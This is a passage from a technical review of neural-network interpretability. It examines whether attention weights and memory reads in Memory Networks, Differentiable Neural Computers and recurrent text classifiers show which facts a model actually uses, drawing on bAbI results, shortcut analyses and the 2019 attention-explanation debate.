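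Asked whether the triangle is above the red square, the network answered "no", but the correct answer is "yes". All its attention weight was on the supporting facts, but the story contained no other sentences, so the match with the labels is not evidence that the network can find them. The error came from how the network used the two sentences. Errors were common on task 17, where this version of the network got 40.7% of the questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

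The equations suggest why the task is hard. If the weights did not depend on the question, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" would be one number from the question plus one number from the story. Take two stories, one with the triangle above the square and one with it below, and ask about each whether the triangle is above and whether it is below. Two of the four answers should be "yes", so their differences must add up to a positive number. The other two should be "no", so their differences must add up to a negative number. But both totals consist of the same four numbers, one from each question and one from each story, so at least one answer must be wrong. To get all four right, the network has to shift weight between the sentences depending on the question. Part of the reasoning in this task therefore has to happen in the weights, and it would be a mistake to read them as a measure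 of how relevant each sentence is.

Task 19 asks for a route between two rooms. The printed story says that the garden is south of the kitchen and east of the bedroom, so the way from the kitchen to the bedroom is south, then west. In all three hops, the network gave a weight of 1.00 to an irrelevant sentence, "The hallway is north of the kitchen." It answered "north, north", which doesn't lead to any place the story describes. The heatmap helps explain the failure, since the network attended to a sentence that mentions the kitchen and answered with the direction in it. This version got 66.5% of task 19 questions wrong.

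Even with 10,000 training questions per task, the Memory Network trained on labelled supporting facts still got 24.6% of task 17 and 31.9% of task 19 wrong. Weston and colleagues thought both tasks seemed to need a general search algorithm built into the model. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut the End-to-End network's errors to 18.6% and 2.3% without one. They made its vectors larger and set the negative entries of the query to zero after each hop. Setting these entries to zero lets the network combine what it has read in ways that addition alone doesn't allow. They call this second change crucial, but the published results don't separate its effect from that of the larger vectors.

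### How often the weights match

One story per task cannot show how often the weights match the labels. Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that the network focuses on the correct sentences "on most of the tasks", but they give no rate of agreement over a test set. They don't explain how they chose the stories, though the inclusion of clear failures suggests that they didn't pick only the best ones. Some training runs failed badly, so they trained each network ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest training error. The heatmaps show only that run, and the networks from the other nine may have put their weight on different sentences.

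Even the printed examples omit some of the attention weight. In the milk story, the weights for hop 1 add up to 0.94. In an example from task 18, on the relative sizes of objects, the five printed weights for hop 1 add up to 0.21, so most of the weight was on positions that the table omits. Showing a few examples remained common. *Universal Transformers* (2018), which introduced a later model that also answers bAbI questions, shows its attention on "a couple of examples".

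In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) measured agreement over whole test sets. They retrained the End-to-End network with 1,000 questions per task and gave it as many hops as the task has supporting facts. For each question, they took the sentence with the largest weight in each hop and checked whether the sequence matched the labelled one exactly. They compared the network with their own model, which scores whole sequences of sentences, including how well each sentence follows the one before it.

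| Task | End-to-End: answers right | End-to-End: exact facts | Sequence model: answers right | Sequence model: exact facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: two supporting facts | 87.3% | 46.8% | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| 3: three supporting facts | 52.6% | 1.4% | 40.5% | 0.1% |
| 13: compound coreference | 95.6% | 14.8% | 97.0% | 36.4% |
| 15: basic deduction | 100.0% | 59.3% | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| 16: basic induction | 97.1% | 91.0% | 97.9% | 85.6% |
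| 17: positional reasoning | 61.1% | 23.9% | 60.6% | 49.6% |
| 18: size reasoning | 86.4% | 3.3% | 92.2% | 3.9% |

Over the ten tasks for which Kim and colleagues could check the facts, the End-to-End network answered 79.9% of questions correctly on average, but its per-task rates for reading the exact labelled facts average only 36.7%. The paper's summary row gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its individual entries. On task 2, the network read the labelled sequence in 46.8% of stories, so about half of its attention plots for that task would look perfect.

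These rates understate how often the network reads relevant sentences, because a network that read both supporting facts in the wrong order, or read the same one twice, would count as wrong. In a two-sentence story like the one from task 17, every hop lands on a supporting fact, yet choosing a sentence at random in each hop would produce the correct sequence only 25% of the time. The answer rates also come from whichever of 20 training runs did best on held-out questions, while the fact rates are averages over the ten best runs. Subtracting one from the other therefore wouldn't give the share of questions that a network answered correctly from the wrong sentences.

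Comparing the two models is more informative because both were scored by the same criterion. On task 2, the sequence model found the exact facts far more often than the End-to-End network but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. On task 15, both answered every question correctly, although their rates of finding the exact facts differed by 30 percentage points. Kim and colleagues observed that on many tasks a model needs only the first or the last fact to predict the answer. The labels mark every sentence that the intended reasoning uses, but a network can do without some of them if the others reveal the answer.

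### Counting colours

Task 16 has a shortcut that skips the intended reasoning. A typical question asks for the colour of Greg, who is a swan, in a story where Lily is also a swan and Lily is white. The intended method is to find what animal Greg is, find another animal of that kind and give its colour. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, noticed that the correct colour often occurs more than once in the story. In one of their examples, Lily is a frog and the story calls three other characters yellow and one white. Another frog is yellow, so the intended method gives "yellow", but choosing the most frequent colour gives the same answer.

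Franke and colleagues worked out how well counting would do on the 9,000 stories in their training set:

| Stories | Number | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct colour is the most frequent | 3,449 | 1 | 3,449 |
| The correct colour ties with another | 1,370 | 1/2 | 685 |
| The correct colour occurs only once | 4,181 | 1/4 | 1,045 |
| Total | 9,000 | | 5,179 |

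This gives 57.5% correct, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four colours. The figure is somewhat generous, because a network that always followed the rule would choose the wrong colour, rather than guess, when the correct colour occurs once and another occurs twice. If that happened in all 4,181 stories of the last kind, counting would still be right 45.9% of the time, so the true rate for strictly following the rule lies between 45.9% and 57.5%.

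Soft reads make the shortcut easy to learn. If a network spreads its weight evenly over the sentences that mention a colour, the read adds up their colour vectors, and the most frequent colour gets the largest total. Several versions of the End-to-End network got between 46% and 52% of task 16 wrong, which is about the error rate that choosing the most frequent colour would produce. These included the larger network that did well on task 19, which got 51.8% wrong.

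Other versions avoided the shortcut. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the softmax from the reads of one of the failing networks at the start of training and put it back later, its error fell from about 52% to 1.6%. The version behind the printed heatmaps had an error of only 0.4%, too low for counting to be its general method. In its example, the question is what colour Greg is. Hop 1 gives a weight of 0.76 to "Greg is a frog", hop 2 gives 0.98 to "Brian is a frog", and hop 3 gives 1.00 to "Brian is yellow". The heatmap suggests what the network does instead of counting, but could not rule out counting by itself, because in any single story the network might have reached the same colour either way.

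Other bAbI tasks besides task 16 also have shortcuts. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models that saw the story but not the question. These models answered more than half of the questions correctly on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on some tasks they matched a model that saw both. Several tasks have only "yes" and "no" as answers, so accuracy above 50% is not always impressive. But when a model does as well without the question as with it, its accuracy is not evidence that it looks up the facts relevant to the question.

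### The same accuracy with different reads

Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, also worried that networks could exploit repetition in bAbI, and they built a task that requires a model to connect separate memories. The memory holds pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C. The model then receives A and must choose between C and a lure, an image from another chain. No stored pair contains both A and C, so the model has to connect them through B.

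Their model, MEMO, builds on the End-to-End network but learns how many hops to make. After each hop, a separate component determines whether to read again, based partly on how much the weights have changed from the previous hop. On chains of three images, MEMO learned to make three hops. In the query that Banino and colleagues plotted, the first hop retrieved the pair A and B. The second put most of its weight on the pair B and C, with a little on the lure, and the third confirmed the choice. This looks much like the milk story, with B as the link instead of John.

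Another trained copy of MEMO used seven hops and was just as accurate, but its pattern of reads was very different. Banino and colleagues take this as an indication that the algorithm depends on the number of hops. The comparison shows that a network can solve the task without producing the sensible-looking three-step pattern, and that the pattern cannot be predicted from accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence that the two copies followed different algorithms, because some of the seven reads may not have affected the answer. Blanking each hop in turn would show which reads the second copy needed, and those might form the same chain from A through B to C.

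## The Differentiable Neural Computer: decoding the slots, and a controller that ignores them

Two years after the Neural Turing Machine, its three creators and a larger group at DeepMind introduced a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016). Besides plotting memory access, they trained a decoder to translate the memory's contents into readable facts. DeepMind's announcement, *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016), describes visualising which locations the controller read "to produce what answers". That wording treats reading a location as the same thing as using its contents to produce the answer. Other researchers later found DNCs whose answers hardly depended on the memory.

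### Choosing a slot

The DNC keeps the Neural Turing Machine's controller, memory matrix, soft reads and content lookup, but replaces the shift to a neighbouring slot with two new mechanisms for choosing where its heads read and write.

Allocation finds free space by keeping a usage number between 0 and 1 for each slot. The number rises when the write head writes to the slot and can fall after a read, so new data can go to the least used slot. Temporal links record the order of writing in a matrix L, in which L[i, j] is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot i immediately after slot j. Multiplying L by a read head's previous weights moves the head to the slot the network wrote to next, and using the transpose of L moves it to the slot written just before.

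Each read head mixes three sets of weights:

w = π_1 b + π_2 c + π_3 f

Here b and f are the weightings obtained by following the links backward and forward, and c is the weighting from content lookup. The three shares π, which sum to 1, are the head's read mode. Plotting the read mode beside the weights shows how a head reached a slot, which the Neural Turing Machine's plots did not show.

### A journey on the London Underground

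Graves and colleagues trained DNCs on random graphs presented as lists of triples, each giving a starting node, a destination and a label for the connection. In the traversal task, the network then received a start node and a series of connection labels, and had to output the complete triples along the path. They also tested the network, without retraining it, on a map of central London's interchange stations with 84 connections.

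Their figure follows one journey on a smaller part of the map, with seven stations and 18 connections. The instructions are to start at Victoria and take the Victoria line north twice, the Central line east, the Northern line south, the Piccadilly line west, the Bakerloo line north and the Central line east again. The last leg runs from Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road. The figure breaks the process down as follows:

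1. While the map comes in, the write weights show the network putting each connection in a separate slot. It then stores the instructions in the same way.
2. During the answer, one read head follows the temporal links forward through the instructions. The other uses content lookup to find the connections.
3. For the last leg, the decoder translates the second head's lookup key as a triple with a starting station and a line but no destination.
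4. The decoder translates the slot that this key retrieves as the complete triple, including Tottenham Court Road.

The decoder is a set of logistic-regression classifiers, which predict a category from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Stations and lines have three-digit codes, so a triple has nine digits, and the decoder has one classifier for each. Graves and colleagues trained it on 40,000 vectors that the network wrote to memory. For each vector, the correct answer was the triple that arrived at the same step. For the figure, they applied the decoder only to the key and the retrieved slot. The caption also attributes the labels beside all the other slots to the decoder, but according to the methods section, these are the input triples, each placed beside the slot that received the strongest write.

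| Evidence | What it supports | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write weights | The last lookup went to the slot written when the Oxford Circus–Tottenham Court Road connection arrived. | Location |
| Decoded slot | The slot holds the destination in a form that a simple classifier can extract. | Content |
| Read mode and decoded key | The head searched by station and line, and the slot supplied the missing destination. | Part of the procedure |
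| Tests with different memory sizes | The network needs roughly one slot per connection. | Dependence on the memory as a whole |

By itself, decoding a slot is weak evidence that the network uses it. The decoder could presumably also recover "Charing Cross to Leicester Square" from its slot, although the journey never takes that connection. Decoding the key is more informative because the model is built to compare the key with every slot when setting the lookup weights. The decoder was never trained on keys, so its success suggests that the network encodes its searches the same way as its facts. It is less certain that the key has no destination, because the decoder could miss one encoded in some other way.

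None of this measures how much the retrieved slot contributed to the output. The read vectors enter the output through their own matrix, so Graves and colleagues could have calculated how far the slot raised the digits for Tottenham Court Road, but they report no such figure. There is better evidence that the network depends on its memory. It had never seen this map in training, so it had to get the destination from the input, through either the memory or the controller's internal state. An LSTM without external memory reached only 37% accuracy on the first and easiest level of traversal training, while DNCs averaged 98.8% on the last. Graves and colleagues also took a network trained with 256 slots and varied the number of slots and connections. The number of slots it needed rose with the number of connections, as expected if each connection had its own slot.

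They also used a decoder to argue that a DNC had made a plan. In a block-moving puzzle, the network received several goals, each a set of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and later had to carry out one of them. A classifier predicted the network's first move from the slots holding that goal with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% from move frequencies alone. It used the slots' contents from just after the network wrote the goal, many steps before the network moved. Graves and colleagues conclude that the network had written its decision to memory.

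But the constraints narrow down the sensible first moves, especially when combined with the positions of the blocks, which the network also received as input. A classifier might predict the first move from that information even if the network had not yet computed it. Comparing that classifier with one trained on the goal and the starting board would have helped to show whether the network had already computed the move. And even if a plan was in memory, the network could have left it unused and computed the move again when it was needed.

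### The search for shortest paths

On the Underground map, the DNC completed 98.8% of random seven-step traversals but found a shortest path in only 55.3% of four-step cases. In the shortest-path task, the network received two stations and had to find the route itself. It had ten planning steps without input, then named one connection at a time. Graves and colleagues restricted its choice to connections leaving the current station, so it couldn't make an illegal move.

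The researchers base their account of the network's method on a video of its memory reads. They write that the video "suggests" a search outward from both stations until a connecting path appears. A complete search of this kind always finds a shortest path, but the network failed in almost half the cases, so it either searched unreliably or did something else that looked similar. Its training didn't require perfection either, since it could pass a lesson when 80% of its routes were at most one step too long.

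Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, returned to this task and found that using ten planning steps was part of the problem. They trained some networks with ten steps and others with one step per connection in the graph, then tested both with 0 to 300 steps. The ten-step networks worked only with about 5 to 15 steps and became less accurate with more. The others needed roughly one step per connection, even on graphs much larger than those in training, and mostly stayed accurate with extra steps.

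This is better evidence about procedure than the video, because a network that finishes a search and holds the result should tolerate extra time. But accuracy fluctuated with the number of steps in some of the better networks, and a different random starting point could produce a network that failed to generalise. Shamshoum and colleagues took one that had failed on associative recall and trained it further with a random number of extra planning steps. It learned to hold its answer and did better on long inputs. Adding a fixed number of steps had no noticeable effect.

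Part of a network's procedure may also be in the controller, which an access plot doesn't show. In *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, Ofner and Kern (2021) observed that when DNCs generalised to longer inputs, their controllers' sequences of internal states often contained loops, which might correspond to loops in a program.

### Answers that bypass the memory

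The best of 20 DNCs that Graves and colleagues trained on the bAbI questions got 3.8% of the answers wrong. The average over all 20 was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Franke and colleagues looked for the reason in the equation for the output:

y = W_h h + W_μ μ + b

The vector h comes from the controller, and μ contains what the heads have read. W_h and W_μ are learned matrices, and b is a constant. The first term lets the controller affect the output without using what the heads have read.

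Franke and colleagues measured the memory's influence by computing the output from the memory term alone and comparing its performance with that of the full sum, in networks that differed only in their random starting points. Networks that relied heavily on the memory term performed well. In those that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on finding the correct answer, and any success on the training questions came from overfitting. The read weights in such a network still sum to about 1, so its access plot can look as definite as that of a network that relies on its memory.

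Franke and colleagues suggest that the controller learns to ignore the memory reads early in training, when the reads are still mostly noise and the bypass lets it improve its answers without them.

The test can understate or overstate how much the network relies on earlier facts stored in memory. The controller receives each read as input at the next step, so a fact from memory can reach the answer through the controller's term even when the memory term is small. The network also writes to memory before it reads within the same step, so a large memory term could in principle come from the controller passing its own answer through a slot. The link with performance across training runs makes the first problem less worrying.

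Their remedy, bypass dropout, randomly sets some entries of the controller's vector to zero during training:

y = W_h (h ∘ r) + W_μ μ

Each entry of r is randomly 0 or 1, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A dropout rate of 10% removes a tenth of the controller's direct signal on average, so improving the reads does more to reduce the training loss. At test time, the network uses the full bypass.

Franke and colleagues tested this on a reduced DNC. They had found that the original answered bAbI questions almost entirely through content lookup, so they removed the temporal links. Each figure is the mean over five training runs:

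| Version | Mean error on bAbI |
|---|---|
| Content lookup only | 17.6% |
| With normalised internal signals | 13.6% |
| With bypass dropout | 9.7% |
| With both | 6.3% |

Dropout is also a standard way to reduce overfitting, which may account for some of the gain. But the plots changed as expected too. In a sample story, the improved network avoided storing articles and prepositions, and the memory's influence peaked when the network had to answer.

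Using memory more did not guarantee the intended reasoning. The version with both changes still got 52.1% of task 16 wrong, about the error rate that the colour-counting shortcut would give. Franke and colleagues solved that task by changing the training stories so that counting no longer helped.

### Lookups that depend on the stored values

*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers through Memory Masking* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) identifies a fault in the weights themselves. A lookup key usually specifies only part of what a slot contains, as in the Underground example, where the key had no destination. But cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole slot vector, including the part the network is trying to retrieve, so the values stored there affect how well the slot appears to match.

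Suppose a slot has a tag of 1 in its first entry and data values of 1 in nine other entries, and the key specifies only the tag. The tag matches perfectly, yet the similarity is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If 99 other slots score 0 and the lookup strength β is 5, the right slot gets only 4.7% of the weight. If the comparison covered the tag alone, the similarity would be 1 and the slot would get 60%. A slot with a weaker tag and smaller data values could score higher than the correct one.

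Csordás and Schmidhuber therefore had the controller produce a mask that reduces the irrelevant entries of both key and slot before the comparison. They also erased the contents of slots marked as free, which could otherwise still turn up in a lookup. With both changes, mean error on bAbI fell from 16.9% to 9.5%. Most of the improvement probably came from masking, since adding the mask to a version that already had erasure and sharper temporal links lowered the error from 15.3% to 11.0%.

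A flat row in a DNC's access plot may thus be a side effect of large stored values rather than a sign that the network needed many slots. Memory size also matters. When Shamshoum and colleagues enlarged a shortest-path network's memory from 200 slots to 1,000, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, although Graves and colleagues had described the DNC's behaviour as independent of memory size as long as the memory was not full. Shamshoum and colleagues attribute the drop to lookup weights spreading over the extra slots. Sharpening the softmax restored much of the performance.

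On a task that required copying several sequences in turn, Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that the original DNC handled short versions by using a different key each time. They considered this difficult to prove because the keys and the written vectors are hard to interpret. The Underground decoder was trained on known triples, but there are no such labels for keys that the network learns on its own.

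### Memory reads as explanations

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi simplified the DNC so that its reads could serve as explanations, in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (2020). In the original DNC, the write head can find an old slot by its content and add to it, so it is hard to tell which input a later read refers to. They removed that ability, so the network writes each new item to free space. They also removed the temporal links and adopted bypass dropout.

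The system records which input the network was processing when it wrote to each memory slot, and which slots the network reads most while making a prediction. It then ranks parts of the input by how often the network reads the slots written while processing them. One task was a maze with a 25-step corridor, where every step showed a symbol but only one symbol told the agent which way to turn at the end. The starting position indicated which step mattered. In trained agents, one of the two most-read slots had usually been written at that step, and this happened at least 60% of the time even in the worst runs. Two steps chosen at random would include it 8% of the time.

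The harder test was the Story Cloze Test, in which a model reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. In one example, Neil takes a ferry to Sicily, and the network correctly chooses the ending in which he enjoys the island. The system assigns 87.2% of the reads to the sentence about taking the ferry and 12.7% to the one calling the island "breathtakingly beautiful". Most people would give the island's beauty as the reason for choosing that ending. This mismatch makes the explanation less plausible, but doesn't show that it is unfaithful.

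To test faithfulness, La Rosa and colleagues gave the network a single sentence from each story and checked whether it made the same choice as with all four. On the test set, the most-read sentence reproduced the choice in 63.8% of cases, a random sentence in 55.6% and the least-read sentence in 53.6%. Guessing between the two endings would give about 50%. The ranking therefore carries only a little information about what influences the network. La Rosa and colleagues call the top sentences "prime implicants", a term from logic for a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a result, but these sentences don't meet that definition because they failed to reproduce the choice in more than a third of cases. Single sentences are unlike the stories the network trained on, which may have lowered all three figures.

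The bypass remained, so La Rosa and colleagues also set the controller's output to zero. Accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 68.8%, so the memory term was enough for most of the network's performance. This doesn't show that the memory was necessary, and they report no matching test with the memory output set to zero. An LSTM model without external memory also scored 72.1% on this task.

Two further checks tested whether the ranking depends on what the network has learned. In an untrained network, the most-read and least-read sentences reproduced the choice about equally often (56.0% and 55.4%), as expected if the ranking reflects learning. In a network trained on shuffled labels, the order reversed, with the most-read sentence reproducing the choice 51.8% of the time and the least-read 62.8%. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that this network had learned to pick the ending least similar to what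 it read. If so, the reads still influenced the answer, but the most-read sentence was no longer the one that best predicted it.

In a later thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), La Rosa acknowledges that the network may sometimes answer from the controller alone, without using its memory, and suggests using gradients to detect such cases. La Rosa also warns against explanations at the level of single words, because each slot stores a state of the LSTM controller, which carries information from earlier words. The highest score can therefore fall on the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

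La Rosa addresses the second problem in Memory Wrap, a successor for images whose slots hold separately encoded training images. It replaces the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, so an image with zero weight contributes nothing to the read. The network still passes its encoding of the current image directly to the final classifier, which can therefore bypass the memory.

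## Recurrent text models: the 2019 dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

A DNC's controller can answer without using its memory, but the text models in the 2019 dispute can't bypass attention, because the layer that makes the prediction receives only the output of the attention read. Their heatmaps can still mislead because the network mixes information from different words before attention reads it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention in these models largely fails to explain predictions. Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not support so general a conclusion.

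### One read over a recurrent encoder

In Jain and Wallace's main model, an encoder turns the words of a text into vectors h_1, h_2 and so on, one per word, called hidden states. The encoder consists of two LSTMs, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, so the state at any word can carry information from every other word. An attention layer gives each state a weight α_t, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

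ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t

Here θ is a set of learned numbers and σ converts the result into probabilities. In question answering, the query that sets the weights encodes the question. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained models with an "average" encoder, which processes each word separately, so h_t depends only on word t.

"Attention is not Explanation" used seven two-way classification tasks. Two involved classifying sentiment, in single sentences (the SST dataset) and in IMDB film reviews. Three others were spotting drug side effects in tweets, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and telling world news from business news. The last two used hospital discharge summaries, one on diabetes and one on types of anaemia. The paper also used SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For question answering,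 it used the bAbI tasks with one, two and three supporting facts, and CNN news articles in which the model fills a blank with a person, place or organisation mentioned in the article.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

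"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights rank the words in a text with the rankings from two other measures. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in output after deleting the word. The paper compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.5 means that the two measures agree on three pairs out of four.

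With the LSTM encoder, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 across the classification tasks, and the mean correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. With the average encoder, the correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.60 and 0.79. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing.

But the equations suggest that the low correlation has a more limited meaning. With the average encoder, word t affects the output only through its own state, so its gradient is α_t multiplied by a factor for that word, which builds in some agreement with attention. With the LSTM encoder, word t can affect every state, so its gradient sums its effects through all the states, each multiplied by that state's attention weight. If the word "waste" strongly shapes the state at a neighbouring word and the network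 attends to that neighbour, the gradient will be large for "waste" while the heatmap highlights the neighbour. Both would be correct, because the heatmap ranks states by their attention weights, while gradients rank words by their effect on the output.

A low correlation is good evidence against reading the heatmap as a ranking of words by importance, but it is not evidence that the weights inaccurately reflect what the network retrieves.

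In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) conclude that someone who wants to know which words mattered most should use a method designed for that purpose, such as gradients, which follow the whole path from the words to the output. They see no compelling reason to use attention instead. Gradients are not a perfect standard either, since they can be close to zero for an important word when the network is already very confident. Jain and Wallace likewise say that their comparison measures are not ground truth.

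### Shuffled and substituted weights

To test whether different weights lead to different predictions, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and replaced only the weights. They measured the change in output by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities:

TVD(ŷ_1, ŷ_2) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ_1i − ŷ_2i|

If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the TVD is 0.1. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

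JSD(α_1, α_2) = ½ KL(α_1 ‖ m) + ½ KL(α_2 ‖ m)

Here m is the average of the two sets, and KL(a ‖ m) = Σ_i a_i ln(a_i / m_i). The JSD is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no position has nonzero weight in both sets. If one set gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the JSD is 0.37.

In one experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median total variation distance (TVD) between the original and new predictions. Many predictions barely changed, even for texts where one word had most of the weight. The main exception was patients the model had classified as diabetic, where shuffling changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction depends on those words receiving weight.

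In the other experiment, they searched for substitute weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without changing the output by more than a tolerance ε. This tolerance was a TVD of 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. For many texts, the search found substitutes whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. Their best-known example is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The original heatmap highlights "waste" and the substitute highlights other words, including "was", but the model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights.

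Such substitutes exist in a two-class task because the final layer effectively assigns each state one number, z_t = θ · h_t, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. If the states at "waste" and "was" both have z = −4.6, the output is 0.01 whichever of them gets the weight. IMDB reviews have 179 words on average, so many different weightings usually give the same result. The tolerance allows still more when the model is confident. In this example, any weighted average below about −3.9 keeps the output within 0.01 of the original.

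LSTM states also tend to resemble one another. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) identifies this as one reason attention explains these models poorly, and proposes encoders that keep the states more distinct. JSD doesn't account for this similarity, so moving all the weight from "waste" to the next word gives the maximum divergence even if the two states are almost the same.

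### Questions that depend on a particular fact

Question answering is closer to the memory tasks, because the model has to find something specific in the text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, trained similar models on the same question-answering datasets and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled the weights. The table combines their results with Jain and Wallace's correlations for the LSTM encoder:

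| Task | Jain and Wallace: accuracy | τ with gradients | τ with leave-one-out | Vashishth and colleagues: accuracy | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 100% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 96.1% | 28.3% |
| bAbI, two facts | 65% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 95.8% | 27.5% |
| bAbI, three facts | 64% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 92.8% | 26.1% |
| CNN articles | 64% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 63.4% | 8.6% |

On the two-fact task, attention was essentially uncorrelated with either measure of importance. But rank correlation is a harsh test for long stories. The three-fact stories average 421 tokens. If only five tokens in a story of that length mattered, about 98% of all pairs would consist of two tokens that didn't matter, and the correlation could be close to zero even if attention picked out exactly the right five.

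Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but answer that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, which was generally much higher. This is only a partial answer, because both measures estimate the effect of changing a word and may agree even when the effects are tiny.

Shuffling the attention weights reduced performance far more in question answering than in text classification, where Vashishth and colleagues' models lost 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers argue that attention in single-text classification works as a gate that adjusts how strongly each word counts, whereas in question answering the weights also depend on a second text, the question.

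The architecture accounts for much of the difference. In these models, the question affects the output only through the attention weights, so a model with uniform weights can't use the question. SNLI models have the same structure, with one sentence setting the weights over the other. When Vashishth and colleagues trained one with uniform weights, it got 33.9% right, about what guessing among three answers would give. So these models need non-uniform weights for these tasks, but this doesn't show that the weights fall on the supporting fact.

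Jain and Wallace also found substitute weights for question answering. In one example, a bAbI story says that John travels to the garden and then Sandra travels to the garden, and the question asks where Sandra is. The substitute weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the substitutes in the printed question-answering examples select another occurrence of the correct word. In this story, "garden" in John's sentence gives the same answer as "garden" in Sandra's.

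The example therefore shows that a right answer doesn't prove the model read the right fact. It is weak evidence about whether the model generally depends on Sandra's sentence. To test that, one could change John's sentence so that he goes to the hallway, then move the attention weight to it. If the model retrieves the place from whichever sentence it attends to, it should answer "hallway".

Vashishth and colleagues' models answered 95.8% of the two-fact questions with one read, while the End-to-End Memory Network, which stores each sentence separately, needed two. A recurrent encoder can combine information from several sentences in one state, so a heatmap with a single bright word may show only the final step of a retrieval that took place mostly in the encoder.

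### Erasing the most-attended item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether the weights show which states matter to the layers after the read, leaving aside what the encoder had done to the words. They set a state's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without rescaling, the read would have been artificially small, unlike any input the final layer had received in training.

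Their main model attends to the words of each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors. For every test document, they erased either the sentence with the most attention or a random other one:

| Dataset | Only the top sentence changes the decision | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB (ratings) | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
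| Amazon (ratings) | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp (ratings) | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

The most-attended sentence clearly mattered more than a random one. But erasing it left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of documents, even though the documents had only 4 to 16 sentences on average. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread across sentences. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. A sentence may therefore have contributed to the decision even if erasing it changes nothing.

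*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* later described Serrano and Smith's findings more dramatically, stating that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". In the table above, erasing the random sentence alone changed the decision in fewer than 3% of documents.

Serrano and Smith next erased states one after another until the decision changed. A good importance ranking should change the decision with few erasures. Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking in more than half of the documents.

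Ranking states by the product of the weight and its gradient was often the most efficient method. This fits the distinction between location and contribution, because the gradient reflects how much a state would add to the decision per unit of weight, and multiplying it by the weight approximates how much the state actually adds.

The encoder again made a large difference. Models without one changed their decision after far fewer erasures, and in those models attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until most states were erased. Serrano and Smith take this as a sign that the encoder spreads evidence from a few words over many states.

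### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them. The search also picked substitute weights for each text separately, without requiring that a single model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran only on two-class tasks, leaving question answering to future work.

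Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether each task needs attention by retraining the models with all the attention weights in a text fixed at the same value. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by less than 0.01. They concluded that these tasks can't show whether attention explains a prediction, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped them.

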